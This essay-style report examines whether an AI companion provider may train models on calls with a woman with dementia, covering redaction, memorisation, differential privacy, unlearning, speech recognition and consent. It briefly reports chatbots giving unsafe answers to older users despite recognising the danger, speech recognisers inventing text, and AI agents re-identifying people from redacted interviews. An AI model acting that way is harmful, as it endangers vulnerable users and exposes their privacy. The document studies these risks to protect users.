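Joan can fully withdraw her conversations from training only before the run begins, and only if the provider still has the key and can recall every copy. Destroying the key early protects her if someone steals the pool, but it brings forward her deadline for withdrawing. The provider would do better to keep the key locked away separately for as long as the pool exists, and to tell Joan and Pat the date the training set becomes final.

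### Why life stories are hard to disguise

Researchers have tested redaction software mainly on medical documents, which are more orderly than phone conversations. In *DialogPII*, Roller, Czehmann and colleagues (2026) point out that people on the phone leave sentences unfinished, interrupt each other and reveal things without warning. Speech recognition also adds errors. If it transcribes "Alison" as "a listen", a program looking for names may miss the name.

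Roller and colleagues wrote artificial conversations in 11 languages, including therapy sessions and emergency calls, and marked 19 kinds of personal detail. They included words such as "daughter" because family relations help to identify a speaker. On a 100-point scale that penalises both missed details and false alarms, their basic detector averaged 91, scoring 95 in English and 83 in Arabic. They only partly covered indirect clues to identity, which are difficult to mark consistently.

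Joan's calls consist largely of indirect clues to her identity. The post office, the choir and the thirty years of giving blood each fit thousands of people, but together they might fit only her, and she will mention all of them repeatedly over 200 calls. The calls also describe Alison, who never agreed to be included in a dataset. Deleting every reference to Alison would protect her, but many of the calls would no longer make sense.

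A recording can also identify Joan by her voice. Roller and colleagues mention two ways to produce redacted audio. One is to cut the sensitive moments out of the original, which leaves her voice on everything else. The other is to have a synthetic voice read the redacted transcript, which removes her voice along with the pauses and hesitations that a dementia researcher may need. Software that disguises a voice falls somewhere between the two, but it doesn't remove identifying details she mentions, such as the post office.

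### How much redaction misses

*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight language models and two specialised programs redacted 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston. The best performer overall removed 96% of the 5,322 identifying details that human annotators had marked, but nearly three-quarters of those details were dates, which are relatively easy to spot. Even the leading models found only 50–78% of the unusual identifiers that fit no standard category.

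The human annotators also missed some identifying details. The language models removed 414 details that were not on the annotators' list, and an expert who checked 49 of them found that all were genuine. Many were local names, such as the hospital's abbreviation. When told to look for such names, the best model found 48 of the 61 it had missed. A companion provider could likewise give its software a list of Joan's relatives and neighbours, but would then have to protect the list.

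The best recent result comes from *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), which describes a toolkit that missed 10 of 889 identifiers in nursing notes, compared with 35 and 24 for two older tools. Because the model runs locally, a provider would not have to send the text to an outside company for redaction.

Even software with a low error rate can miss many identifying details over many calls. Suppose each of Joan's 200 calls contains 20 such details, or 4,000 in total. Software that misses 4% would leave about 160 of them in place, and software as good as the nursing-note toolkit would leave about 45. Real calls could easily be harder to de-identify than nursing notes.

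#### Identifying someone after the names have gone

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether AI agents could identify people from redacted interviews. Wen and Li generated 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to public web pages. The five strongest systems each named the right person about 47–48% of the time. Wen and Li then masked names, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews from which AI had identified the person. At least one system still identified the person in 85.3% of them.

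That figure combines the successes of several systems, and everyone in the test had a public profile, whereas Joan may have only a photograph in a choir newsletter. But in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), an AI agent also identified the publications behind six of 24 real interviews with scientists who had mentioned their published work. A stranger would find it harder to trace Joan online, but anyone in her village could recognise her much more easily.

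#### What one chat reveals

A reader may be able to learn something private about Joan without knowing her name. Wang, Keedy and colleagues measured how much a model could infer from a single chat in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (October 2026). They took 240 profiles from an American health survey, each with 21 attributes such as age, occupation and history of counselling. One model played the person in the profile and another played a supportive chatbot. A third model then read the chat and guessed the attributes.

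It recovered 33% of the average profile with one guess per attribute and 41% with three. All but one of the chats revealed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, even though the simulated users had instructions to treat personal information as private. Longer chats revealed only slightly more than short ones, so keeping calls brief would not help Joan much.

The study's synthetic chats revealed about as many attributes as real counselling sessions, but not the same ones. They revealed the person's level of depression more often (in 86% of chats, compared with 27% of real sessions) and their age less often (47%, compared with 88%). The study therefore probably overstates how much people reveal about their mental health and understates how much they reveal about who they are. It also did not simulate dementia.

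#### Letting the speaker edit

Speakers can sometimes remove private details themselves. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. Some participants could edit their transcripts before the researchers received them, and some of this group also had software that highlighted personal details and suggested replacements. The software reduced personal information without significantly harming the quality of the answers. People who edited without it sometimes added new disclosures.

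Joan would need help to do this, preferably soon after the call, while she remembers what she meant. The helper would also read whatever she wanted to remove. If Pat helped her edit the Sunday call, Pat would learn about the fall. Joan should therefore choose the helper and be able to skip a call altogether.

### Memorisation and extraction

If an identifying detail survives redaction, a model trained on the conversation may memorise it, meaning that the model's parameters hold the detail in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce memorised text, and a model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract.

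*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes the usual standard of proof for extraction as a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Shorter matches may be coincidence. Cooper applies this standard to a disputed claim that some models can reproduce 85–90% of certain books, a figure that counts matches of only five words. However, researchers have extracted an entire *Harry Potter* novel from Llama 3.1 70B.

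By this standard, a model that outputs "I must get the tea on" to a stranger has not been shown to have memorised Joan's words. The standard suits disputes about books better than disputes about secrets, because a secret can take far fewer than 37 words, as it did when Joan said that she had fallen and that Alison must not know.

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to help with diagnosis, using 10,000 real hospital records. The models became better at diagnosis but also regenerated 3,192 pieces of protected health information from those records. When the researchers read 200 outputs, they found 98 more cases of potentially sensitive material, including family relationships, that standard definitions of protected health information leave out.

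#### Repetition

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reported that models rarely reproduced text they had seen only a few times, and that the chance of reproduction rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data. Models still memorised some text with few copies, so removing duplicates could reduce memorisation but not end it.

Repeating personal details in training data can sharply increase how many of them a model reproduces. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026), Noor, Lyu and Jiang put 50 email addresses and phone numbers into a model's training data, repeating them a different number of times in each version, then gave the model the words that came before each one. The model reproduced none of them after one copy, 36% after five, 90% after ten and 98% after fifty. Another model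 in the study reproduced almost nothing after ten copies, so a number of repetitions that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. All four models were small, with roughly one or two billion parameters.

Joan doesn't repeat herself word for word, but inexact copies also contribute to memorisation. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found that in two of their models, a copy with a tenth of its tokens replaced contributed 0.60 to 0.65 times as much as an exact copy. A paraphrase contributed 0.13 to 0.34 times as much, mostly because it still shared some words with the original.

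These results suggest that people who retell stories may be more exposed than other users, though nobody seems to have tested this. Suppose Joan tells the story of the post office flood 50 times, in different words each time. If the effects of her tellings added up, they would count as roughly 7 to 17 exact copies. In the email experiment, ten copies were enough to extract most items. The total would be higher if she used nearly the same words each time. Ordinary duplicate removal would help little, because it usually searches for long identical passages.

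Memory notes could make this worse. If the provider trains on the model's full input, including the notes added at each call, the note about her fall will appear word for word in the training data once per call. A provider that trains on calls should at least remove the notes first and limit how many calls it uses from any one person.

Removing names from records does little to stop models from memorising the remaining details. In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) added records of artificial patients to the training data, and these records mentioned a medicine with an invented name. Redaction software removed the patients' names and addresses but left the medicine. The models generally memorised the medicine about as well as they did without redaction.

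### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Formally, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr means probability. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. The number δ (delta) allows a small departure from the guarantee, which is called pure when δ is zero. Suppose the record is one of Joan's calls, ε is 0.1 and δ is zero. Including that call can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely than it would be without the call.

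Developers usually achieve this during training by calculating the adjustment each example would make to the model's parameters, capping the size of that adjustment, and adding random noise to the total. As *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, no later processing of the result can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. The protection therefore still applies when others copy the model or build on it, and Joan doesn't have to remember to ask for it.

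#### A conversation is not a person

A differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one record. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), for example, protects single prompts. Joan has made 200 calls. Under pure differential privacy, a privacy-loss limit (ε) of 0.1 for each call gives a limit of 200 × 0.1 = 20 for all of them together.

The difference is so large because ε is an exponent. At 0.1, a result can become at most about 1.1 times as likely. At 20, it can become up to 485 million times as likely, so the guarantee is no longer useful to Joan. That is the worst the guarantee permits, and the real effect may be far smaller. When δ is above zero, the guarantee for a group of calls weakens further. Joan learns very little from a company saying it trains "with differential privacy" unless it also states the values of ε and δ and whether they protect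 a prompt, a call or a person.

#### The cost of protecting whole users

To protect Joan as a person, the developer has to treat all her calls as one record, cap their combined influence, and add enough noise to hide it. Her two-hundredth call then adds very little. In a dataset of two million users, the noise hardly affects what the model learns, because each person's share is tiny. If a companion has only 200 customers, noise that hides one of them can also obscure what the model could learn from the other 199. The noise also tends to hide whatever is unusual about a few speakers, which may be what a developer of speech recognition for people with dementia wants to learn.

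Protecting single examples already makes models much less useful. With ε at 5, Noor and colleagues extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts across their four models. But on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, one model's accuracy fell from 79% to 47%, and another's fell from 54% to 32%, no better than guessing among the three possible answers. *DP-SelFT* (Wu, 2026) also describes a substantial loss of usefulness, which new methods have reduced but not removed.

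Noor and colleagues' guarantee covered one example at a time, so an address that appeared fifty times had much weaker formal protection than ε = 5 suggests. They still could not extract it, so training with noise may protect Joan better in practice than the worst case implies, though stronger attacks might succeed.

Even a privacy guarantee that covers all of a user's data protects only what Joan says herself. If Alison, her brother and a neighbour all use the same companion and all talk about Joan's fall, hiding any one user's contribution leaves the other users' descriptions of the fall in the data.

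### What can be undone after training

Deleting the source files keeps Joan's calls out of the next model's training data but doesn't remove them from the current model. Further training on other data won't reliably remove them either. Li and colleagues found that medical models retained up to 87% of what they had memorised in one stage of training after going through a later stage.

Retraining without Joan's calls reliably removes their influence if nothing else in the data repeats what she said, and developers can plan ahead so that it takes less computation. They can split the data among several smaller models and retrain only the one that used her calls. Or they can leave the main model unchanged and put everything learned from users into an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. If Joan withdraws, the company discards the adapter and trains a new one without her calls. This is much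 more practical than retraining a large model, provided nobody has used the old adapter's output to train something else.

In machine unlearning, the developer tries to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The ideal check is to compare it with a model trained without that data, but this requires the retraining the developer wanted to avoid. Weaker checks can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge after unlearning, and 83% once the unlearned models had undergone routine compression.

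Unlearning is especially unsuitable in Joan's case. She tells the same stories in many calls in slightly different words, so the model may retain a story even after one telling is removed. The company also needs the text of her calls to carry out and test the unlearning, so it has to keep them for longer.

A company that discovers a leak should add a filter to the model's output, which can quickly block a phone number or an exact sentence. The model would still hold the information and might express it in other words. If Joan asks to have her calls taken out of a trained model, an honest company would tell her what it has done and would not call a filter deletion.

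### Lower-risk designs

The simplest protection is to keep less data. A provider can discard the audio as soon as it has a transcript, delete the transcript after a few days, and keep only the notes that help Joan. A note such as "Your son came at four today" could expire the next morning. Automatic deletion suits people with memory loss because they don't have to ask for it. The time limit must also apply to every copy, since a 30-day rule won't protect a call that software moved into a training pool on day three. But short retention can destroy evidence that the companion gave dangerous advice, so the provider could keep calls flagged for safety longer, away from any training data.

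Running the speech recogniser and language model on Joan's own device protects her from the company and from most hackers. However, the model may be less capable, and nobody at the company could notice that she was slurring her words. It also doesn't protect her from her family. If the device keeps readable transcripts in the kitchen, Alison could read them when she visits, which could be worse for Joan than storing them on a distant server.

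A company can use Joan's recordings only to evaluate how accurately its speech recogniser transcribes people with dementia. It runs the finished recogniser on them and counts the mistakes. It never uses the recordings to adjust the recogniser's parameters, so if she withdraws, it can delete them and leave only her small effect on an average score. Somebody may still have to listen to the calls, and the company has to keep them out of the next training set. For many product improvements this would be enough, because the company can use Joan's calls to find the recogniser's faults, then fix them using recordings from people who volunteered for training.

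University researchers can work in a secure research environment. They log in to a controlled computer system, analyse the transcripts there and take away only results that staff have checked. Keeping a single copy of the transcripts makes it simple to withdraw a person's data until the results are published. Staff can easily check a table of averages, but a trained model is much harder to check because its parameters may contain Joan's words. Staff should treat the model as they would the transcripts and release it only if serious attempts to extract the transcripts from it have failed.

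Synthetic conversations can replace some real ones. If a model invents them from general descriptions, there are no participants who might withdraw, and no real relatives appear in them. But invented speakers tend to be too neat. Wang's simulated patients talked about depression more than real patients do, and reviewers of Roller's conversations complained of repeated names and plots. A model asked to imitate dementia may produce a stereotype of it, and a companion trained on that stereotype could serve Joan badly.

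Developers can also have a model rewrite real conversations. Zhao and colleagues compared several methods and found that replacing rare details with plausible fictional ones best balanced privacy and usefulness. In one example, the model changed a patient's name, address and date of birth and replaced an unusual medicine with a common type of entry, but kept ordinary facts such as high blood pressure. Stronger rewriting models generally protected privacy better. The method has no formal privacy guarantee, and the patients in the test were artificial. With Joan's calls, the rewriter would have to recognise that a flood at a post office is a rare detail. It would have to read every private call to find such details, so rewriting is another use of her words and needs the same permission as the other uses.

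## Whether these conversations should be used to train models

Joan's provider can lower the risk by removing the names from her calls, limiting how many it uses and keeping what the model learns from them in a replaceable adapter, but it still has to decide whether to train on her calls at all.

### Five positions

Few people seem to have published arguments about whether to train models on conversations with cognitively impaired users. The closest examples of each position come from rules and practices designed for other purposes.

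The strictest position is that nobody should ever train on these conversations. TalkBank's ban on commercial use of DementiaBank recordings comes close, though TalkBank allows research. A ban is easy to follow, and nobody's capacity to consent has to be assessed. But it overrides the wishes of people such as a retired engineer with early Alzheimer's disease who understands what training involves and wants to contribute.

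A more permissive rule would allow training only if the person consented while she could decide. Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2026), in *The PARLO Dementia Corpus*, describe German recordings made on roughly these terms. The 208 speakers, 125 of whom had mild cognitive impairment or dementia, had to be legally competent and consent in writing. Companies can apply for a licence to use the recordings. This rule would cover more people than one might expect, since Berridge and Turner (2024), in *"Let's Talk Tech" in the Algorithmic Age*, call it a misperception that people with mild to moderate dementia cannot or do not want to take part in decisions. It would still exclude people in later dementia who never consented, and some adults with a severe intellectual disability who were never able to.

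Under research law, studies can include people with cognitive impairment if a proxy agrees, the person assents and the risk is minimal. This approach works less well for training than for an interview, because people can't object to a training run if they don't notice it happening.

Other rules depend on what the model is for. Under the Mental Capacity Act, for example, research on people who cannot consent must concern their condition. A similar rule for training would allow only models that serve people with impairments. But the same recordings can be used to build very different products. *Beyond Manual Transcripts* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that some speech recognisers' transcripts, mistakes included, were better than human transcripts for detecting Alzheimer's disease. A company could therefore collect Joan's speech to understand her better and later use it to screen other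 callers for dementia. The rule would have to restrict each product made from the recordings, as well as the reason for collecting them.

Most general chatbot companies don't know which users are impaired, so in effect they take the fifth position, that impaired users should have the same terms as everyone else. There is also a principled case for this position. Meng and colleagues cite the idea of "dignity of risk", which holds that people with cognitive disabilities should keep the chance to make choices and accept reasonable risks. Diaz and colleagues argue that people with dementia have an equal right to accept risks in research. But that right does little for someone who doesn't know she is taking a risk, so equal terms would be far easier to defend if everyone had to opt in.

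### What speech recognisers get wrong

The case for training is clearest for speech recognition, because a companion that mishears Joan cannot help her. Researchers usually measure recognition accuracy by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing or added words per 100 words spoken. Braun and colleagues tested Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, on their German recordings.

| Task | Healthy | Mild cognitive impairment | Dementia |
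|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a story aloud | 5.0% | 8.2% | 15.2% |
| Describing a picture | 7.6% | 10.5% | 18.5% |
| Retelling the story from memory | 10.8% | 17.7% | 25.2% |

Joan's calls are more like retelling a story than reading one, so the recogniser may get about one word in four wrong.

Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, studied 83 older Americans reading commands to Amazon's Alexa. After adjustment for age and other differences, the speech recognition error rate was about 14 percentage points higher for people with dementia than for healthy people. Mild cognitive impairment made no detectable difference. The gap narrowed when the researchers switched from a small version of Whisper to a medium one, so general progress in speech recognition may solve part of the problem without training on anybody's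 private calls. It probably won't solve all of it, because Braun and colleagues still found a gap with a large version.

Some of these errors could be dangerous. *WhisperD* (Akinrintoyo, Abdelhalim and Salomons, 2025) reports that the standard Whisper models produced no text when a person with dementia spoke too quietly, and made up text when they could not recognize the speech. If Joan murmurs that she has hit her head, the companion may receive no text.

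Training on speech from people with dementia can make speech recognition considerably more accurate. Akinrintoyo and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on 11.39 hours of such speech, and the medium model's word error rate for new speakers fell from 39% to 24%.

Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, used about 950 hours of speech from the Speech Accessibility Project, which does not cover dementia. The character error rate fell from 12.16% to 6.09% for 41 new speakers, and from 14.73% to 7.00% for the seven with Down syndrome.

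Those averages slightly overstate the method's benefit, because different volunteers often read the same sentences. Nguyen and colleagues separately tested new speakers saying sentences that were not in the training data, and errors fell by about a third, from 9.89% to 6.42%. This result is a better guide to a companion's calls, since Joan doesn't read from a list. The gains were largest for people whose speech is recognised least accurately. Their errors on new sentences fell from 51.9% to 30.6%, though a conversation with almost a third of the characters wrong would still be hard to follow.

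### Chatbots and confused users

A companion can recognize every word correctly and still give a bad answer. *GrandGuard* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten chatbots on 500 risky requests from imaginary older users, such as how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. An answer passed only if it mentioned the age-related danger and did not encourage the risky behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 10.2% of the time and GPT-4.1 mini failed 77.4%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

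The standard is demanding, and a fit 70-year-old with a broken light may not want a warning about her age. The requests also represent older people in general, so the failure rates are weak evidence about users who are confused.

The same study gives a reason to doubt that training on more real conversations would fix the problem. When the researchers asked the models directly whether the requests were unsafe, most flagged at least 60% of them. Yet many of the same models still gave unsafe answers, even though they could already recognise the danger.

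Fan and colleagues tried two remedies, neither of which needed private chats. Three researchers wrote 500 examples, and a language model expanded them into thousands. Training a safety filter on these raised its accuracy from 63.3% to 96.2%. A separate tool, which analyses a request and adds safety advice before the chatbot answers, raised DeepSeek-V3.2's share of safe answers from 39.6% to 91.8%. The tests also used constructed requests, so nobody knows how well either remedy would work for someone as confused as Thongbue Wongbandue.

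### How much of the gain needs private calls

All the measured gains in speech recognition came from recordings that people made for research. Volunteers can supply conversation as well as sentences read aloud. Akinrintoyo and colleagues' data included sessions in which five people with dementia talked to a robot about famous places and common sayings. In a 2025 contest that used over 400 hours of volunteers' speech, the best system reached a word error rate of 8.11% (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025, *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*). Nobody seems to have measured how much training on private companion calls would add to these gains.

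A provider will still be tempted by how much speech it can collect from one person. If Joan makes 200 calls of 12 minutes each and talks for half the time, the provider has 20 hours of her speech, about as much audio as the whole PARLO corpus. A recogniser would learn far more about how people differ from 20 hours of speech by 200 volunteers, each speaking for six minutes.

#### Synthetic speech

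Results conflict on whether synthetic speech trains speech recognisers as well as real speech does, and most concern dysarthria, or slurred speech. In *DARS* (2026), recognisers trained on synthetic dysarthric speech did about as well as those trained on real recordings. *Controllable Dysarthric Speech Synthesis with Patient-Specific Conditioning for Speaker-Diverse ASR Augmentation* (2026) found that real speech was best, though by a limited margin.

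Synthetic speech can lower or raise word errors depending on which generator produces it. In *Personalized Fine-Tuning with Controllable Synthetic Speech from LLM-Generated Transcripts* (2025), adding speech from one generator slightly reduced word errors, to 7.57%, while adding more speech from another raised them from 8.24% to 9.14%. Muller and colleagues describe a study in which synthetic speech cut word errors on one collection from 60% to 17%, but the improvement did not carry over to other collections, where error rates were 96% or higher.

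Mixing real and synthetic data looks most practical. *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* (2025) describes earlier work in which synthetic speech alone was not enough to train a speech recogniser from scratch, but a little real speech combined with a lot of synthetic speech worked better than the real speech alone. A developer would therefore still need some volunteers. The developer would also need a generator that imitates the pauses and abandoned sentences of dementia, which is a different task from imitating slurred speech.

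#### Invented conversations

Ordinary language models are poor at playing people with dementia. In *DemMA* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts rated one an average of 1.5 out of 5 for authenticity. The paper notes that such models tend to slip back into fluent, polite speech. Song and colleagues did significantly better by building detailed characters with different types of dementia and memory loss. They produced 2,709 dialogues without using real patients' data.

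For some purposes, invented speech may be better than real recordings. *Beyond Prompt* (2026) needed impaired and unimpaired versions of the same answer, which recordings cannot provide.

In *Evaluation of Personas and Daily Activity Maps to Inform Clinical Care*, Nyamathi, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) tested nine personas, fictional composite people meant to guide the design of a conversational robot. Fifteen carers, clinicians and designers gave them high ratings, the lowest being for completeness. People with dementia were not among the groups recruited, so the ratings cannot show whether they would recognise themselves in the personas.

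#### What volunteers cannot easily supply

The best argument for using some real conversations is that research recordings may leave out people with later dementia. Cohn and colleagues excluded four people with severe impairment, who had struggled to read the commands, and the PARLO study admitted only people who were legally competent. If every data collection excludes such people, speech recognisers may go on failing those whose speech is hardest to understand. But researchers could instead record them in short, supervised sessions, with the safeguards that research law requires, and not use their private calls.

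Private calls also come without anyone to explain them. Boddington (2025), in *Dementia care*, warns that others easily misunderstand people with dementia when observing them through data. In her example, hospital patients try to leave their beds to reach the toilet, and staff come to see them as irrational. Joan says "I must get the tea on" as a polite way of ending a call. An engineer labelling her transcripts could mark this as confusion, and a model trained on that label would learn to ignore her when she says it.

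### Training is hard to reverse

The first objection to training on Joan's calls is that she cannot withdraw them afterwards. A common reply is that people often make irreversible gifts, as Joan did when she gave blood. That is a fair answer for anyone who understands that the gift is irreversible, but Joan thinks the company could "take it all out".

A better reply is to change the training so that she is right. The provider could keep what it learns from her voice in a small adapter used only for her, and delete the adapter along with the recordings if she changed her mind. The fact she failed to grasp at her assessment would no longer apply, so she might well be able to consent. She would also be the one to benefit. Nguyen and colleagues found an error rate of only 0.75% when people repeated sentences they had recorded for training. They treat the value of personal recordings as a hypothesis,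 and Joan rarely repeats a sentence exactly, but the idea is worth testing.

A developer that waits years for perfect data may also lose the users it hoped to help. Cohn and colleagues cite evidence that people who encounter errors early on are less likely to use a voice system later, even if it improves. This is a good reason to start recruiting volunteers now.

### The benefit often goes to others

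A company that trains on Joan's calls takes something valuable from a person who cannot bargain and sells the result mainly to other people. This looks like exploitation even if she comes to no harm. A general chatbot is the worst case, because its buyers have no particular connection to her or her illness.

The most serious argument for training on these conversations is solidarity with future patients. People who recorded their speech decades ago made today's dementia research possible, and someone has to do the same for the next generation. For *Contribution and legacy* (2025), Groenewald, Appleton and colleagues interviewed 28 older New Zealanders about sharing de-identified health records for research. Participants wanted to help other people, give something back to the health service and leave a legacy. They also thought that a person's earlier views on sharing should still count after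 the person can no longer consent.

These interviews support inviting Joan while she can still decide. They give much less support for using her calls without asking, because the participants based their willingness on what the person herself had wanted. Many distrusted private companies, though some saw profit as a normal part of developing medicines. Some expected patients or health institutions to share in any gains. A company could meet that expectation by giving the finished recogniser free to care homes.

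Excluding people with cognitive impairment from the data also harms them, and *Activity and Behavioral Recognition Using Sensing Technology* lists protective rules among the causes of this exclusion. *Artificial intelligence in dementia care* warns that systems trained on unrepresentative data may fail the people missing from it. For example, a fall detector calibrated on younger bodies may misread a frail person's movements. The same concern recurs across the literature that *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in dementia research* surveys.

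But a dataset can represent people with dementia without containing Joan's secrets. The harm of exclusion is a strong argument for recruiting more people with dementia, paying them properly and adapting the sessions to their abilities. It is not an argument for using private calls unless recruitment has failed.

### Secrecy and intimacy

Joan may never learn that her calls were used to train a model, so she would have no chance to complain. A defender of training could say that a use she never notices does her no harm, and that researchers already study health records without most patients knowing.

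Public support for that kind of research comes with conditions. According to *Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors*, participants supported using large, de-identified medical datasets to train AI that predicts strokes, but they expected a transparent process, legal and ethical safeguards, clear health benefits and a sufficient chance to opt out. These conditions give the public some control over a use that individuals may not notice. A company training on Joan's calls could meet several of these conditions, but she cannot make much use of an opt-out.

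The objection from intimacy would remain even if Joan knew. Viranda and colleagues draw on contextual integrity, a theory that judges privacy by whether information is shared in a way that suits the people involved, the kind of information and the setting. On this view, passing a secret meant for a friend to an employer can violate privacy even if nobody is harmed. Joan told her companion about the fall as she might tell a friend, and she never offered it to a developer. A carer in *Mapping Caregiver Needs to AI Chatbot Design* (2025) compared chatting with an AI to therapy, where "you wouldn't want people outside to hear".

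Therapists do learn from their clients, however, and they discuss difficult cases with supervisors. A companion that never learns from intimate talk may respond to it clumsily, and nobody at the company has to listen while software adjusts a model. These are good arguments for training on the conversations, but therapists have professional duties of confidence, and they can explain supervision to clients in terms they understand. A model can also repeat private words to strangers. The provider should first try material that people have produced for training, such as invented dialogues or conversations with volunteers on topics they choose.

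### The comparison with children

Microsoft and Google already keep teenagers' chats out of training by default, even though a 17-year-old may understand training better than her parents do. The maker of a dementia companion would therefore have difficulty arguing that the same protection is excessive for Joan.

The comparison fails on values because Joan has 78 years of choices behind her, while the parents of a two-year-old can only guess what their child will care about. An adult's past values could therefore justify including her in a project when a guess about a toddler's could not. Joan's choices support both including her and leaving her out, since she gave blood but kept her phone number private. An adult with a lifelong intellectual disability may never have formed a view about data, but she has present likes and dislikes, and she may understand a simple explanation.

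Unlike most children, Joan probably won't be able to object later, so a mistake about her is harder to discover. This difference is smaller for training, because a person who objects at 18 can prevent further use of what they said at eight, but it's too late for a model that has already trained on it.

Treating adults like children would also do harm. Parents generally have legal authority to decide for a young child, but Alison has no such authority over Joan, whom the law presumes capable. Unlike an age limit, a ban based on a dementia diagnosis would last for the rest of a person's life, and it would cover many people who can still decide. Companies should copy the protective default from their rules for children, but not the parental consent requirement.

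### What people say about reuse

No study seems to have asked people with dementia whether a company may train models on their conversations with an AI companion. The closest evidence is about research data, health records and robots.

Diaz and colleagues report that many people affected by dementia may be quite positive about researchers reusing their data. They were concerned about for-profit companies and about whether the data would leave Europe. Ethical approval and clear data protection rules could reassure them.

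Green, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Social robot design preferences as reported by stakeholders*, surveyed 11 people with dementia, 90 people who cared for a family member or friend, and 15 professionals. Respondents accepted robots that store personal preferences if this improved safety or made conversations more personal. This supports keeping memory notes, but it isn't evidence either way on using conversations to train models for other customers.

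Carers are not consistently more or less cautious about privacy than the people they look after, so a provider cannot assume that a relative's answer will be more cautious. Hu and colleagues found that younger caregivers worried more about privacy than older people did, and recommend asking both for consent. But the American mothers Berridge and Wetle interviewed were more protective of their privacy than their children were.

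Some carers want more information before they decide. In *Cultural Feasibility of Conversational Robots for Dementia Care in India*, a carer did not want to reveal her mother's medicines "if I don't know how the data is being handled". Others have given up on privacy, like the carer in *Mapping Caregiver Needs to AI Chatbot Design* who felt that "the cat's out of the bag". A company should not treat this resignation as approval to train models on the conversations.

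Some people with dementia want better tools. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* quotes one who wrote that such a product "would be amazing for me". Another wanted step-by-step help with daily life and doubted that the proposed applications would provide it. The evidence suggests that people care a great deal about who receives their data and for what purpose, and a single switch for "training" doesn't let them express those preferences.

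### A decision table for Joan's provider

If a person consents while she is capable, that should be enough to train any model on her conversations, as long as she understands which effects of training nobody can undo. If she cannot consent, training a shared model on them needs a much stronger justification. The model should serve people with her condition and need speech that volunteers who can consent cannot supply. An ethics committee should approve the project, someone who knows her should support it, and the developer should be able to remove her contribution.

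The table applies these conditions. If she refuses, has earlier refused in writing, or shows any sign of objecting, her conversations can't be used to train any shared model. The law may forbid some uses that the table allows, especially of health data in Europe.

| Model, and whether the training is reversible | She can decide and agrees | She agreed earlier but can no longer decide | She cannot decide and never agreed | Joan today |
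|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recogniser for her voice alone; the provider can delete it | Yes | Yes, while it helps her | Yes, if it helps her, she is content and those responsible for her care agree | Probably, after a separate assessment |
| A shared recogniser for people with dementia; the provider can retrain it without her | Yes | Only recordings from when she could decide | Only in approved research that meets all the conditions above | Perhaps, after a separate assessment, starting with sentences she reads aloud |
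| The same recogniser, released to other companies; nobody can recall it | Yes, if she understands that it is permanent | Only recordings from when she could decide, if she understood that | No | No |
| A general chatbot with a replaceable adapter | Yes, if she opts in | Only recordings from when she could decide | No | No; she has not agreed, and her calls have no special value for it |
| A general chatbot trained directly on the calls | Yes, if she opts in and understands that it is permanent | Only recordings from when she could decide, if she understood that | No | No |

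The provider could begin with the first row. An assessor would explain to Joan that the computer would practise on her voice to understand her better, that nobody else would use the result, and that she could have it deleted whenever she liked. If she can say this back and wants to go ahead, her consent is valid. The provider should still leave out the call about her fall, because it can learn her voice from the stories about the choir.

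By month 19 she can no longer decide about any of these uses. The personal recogniser can stay for as long as it helps the companion understand her. If she had agreed to contribute to the shared recogniser, the provider could keep the sentences she read for it while she was able to decide, but should add nothing new. If she later says she doesn't want strangers using her voice, the provider should remove those sentences and retrain the shared recogniser without them.
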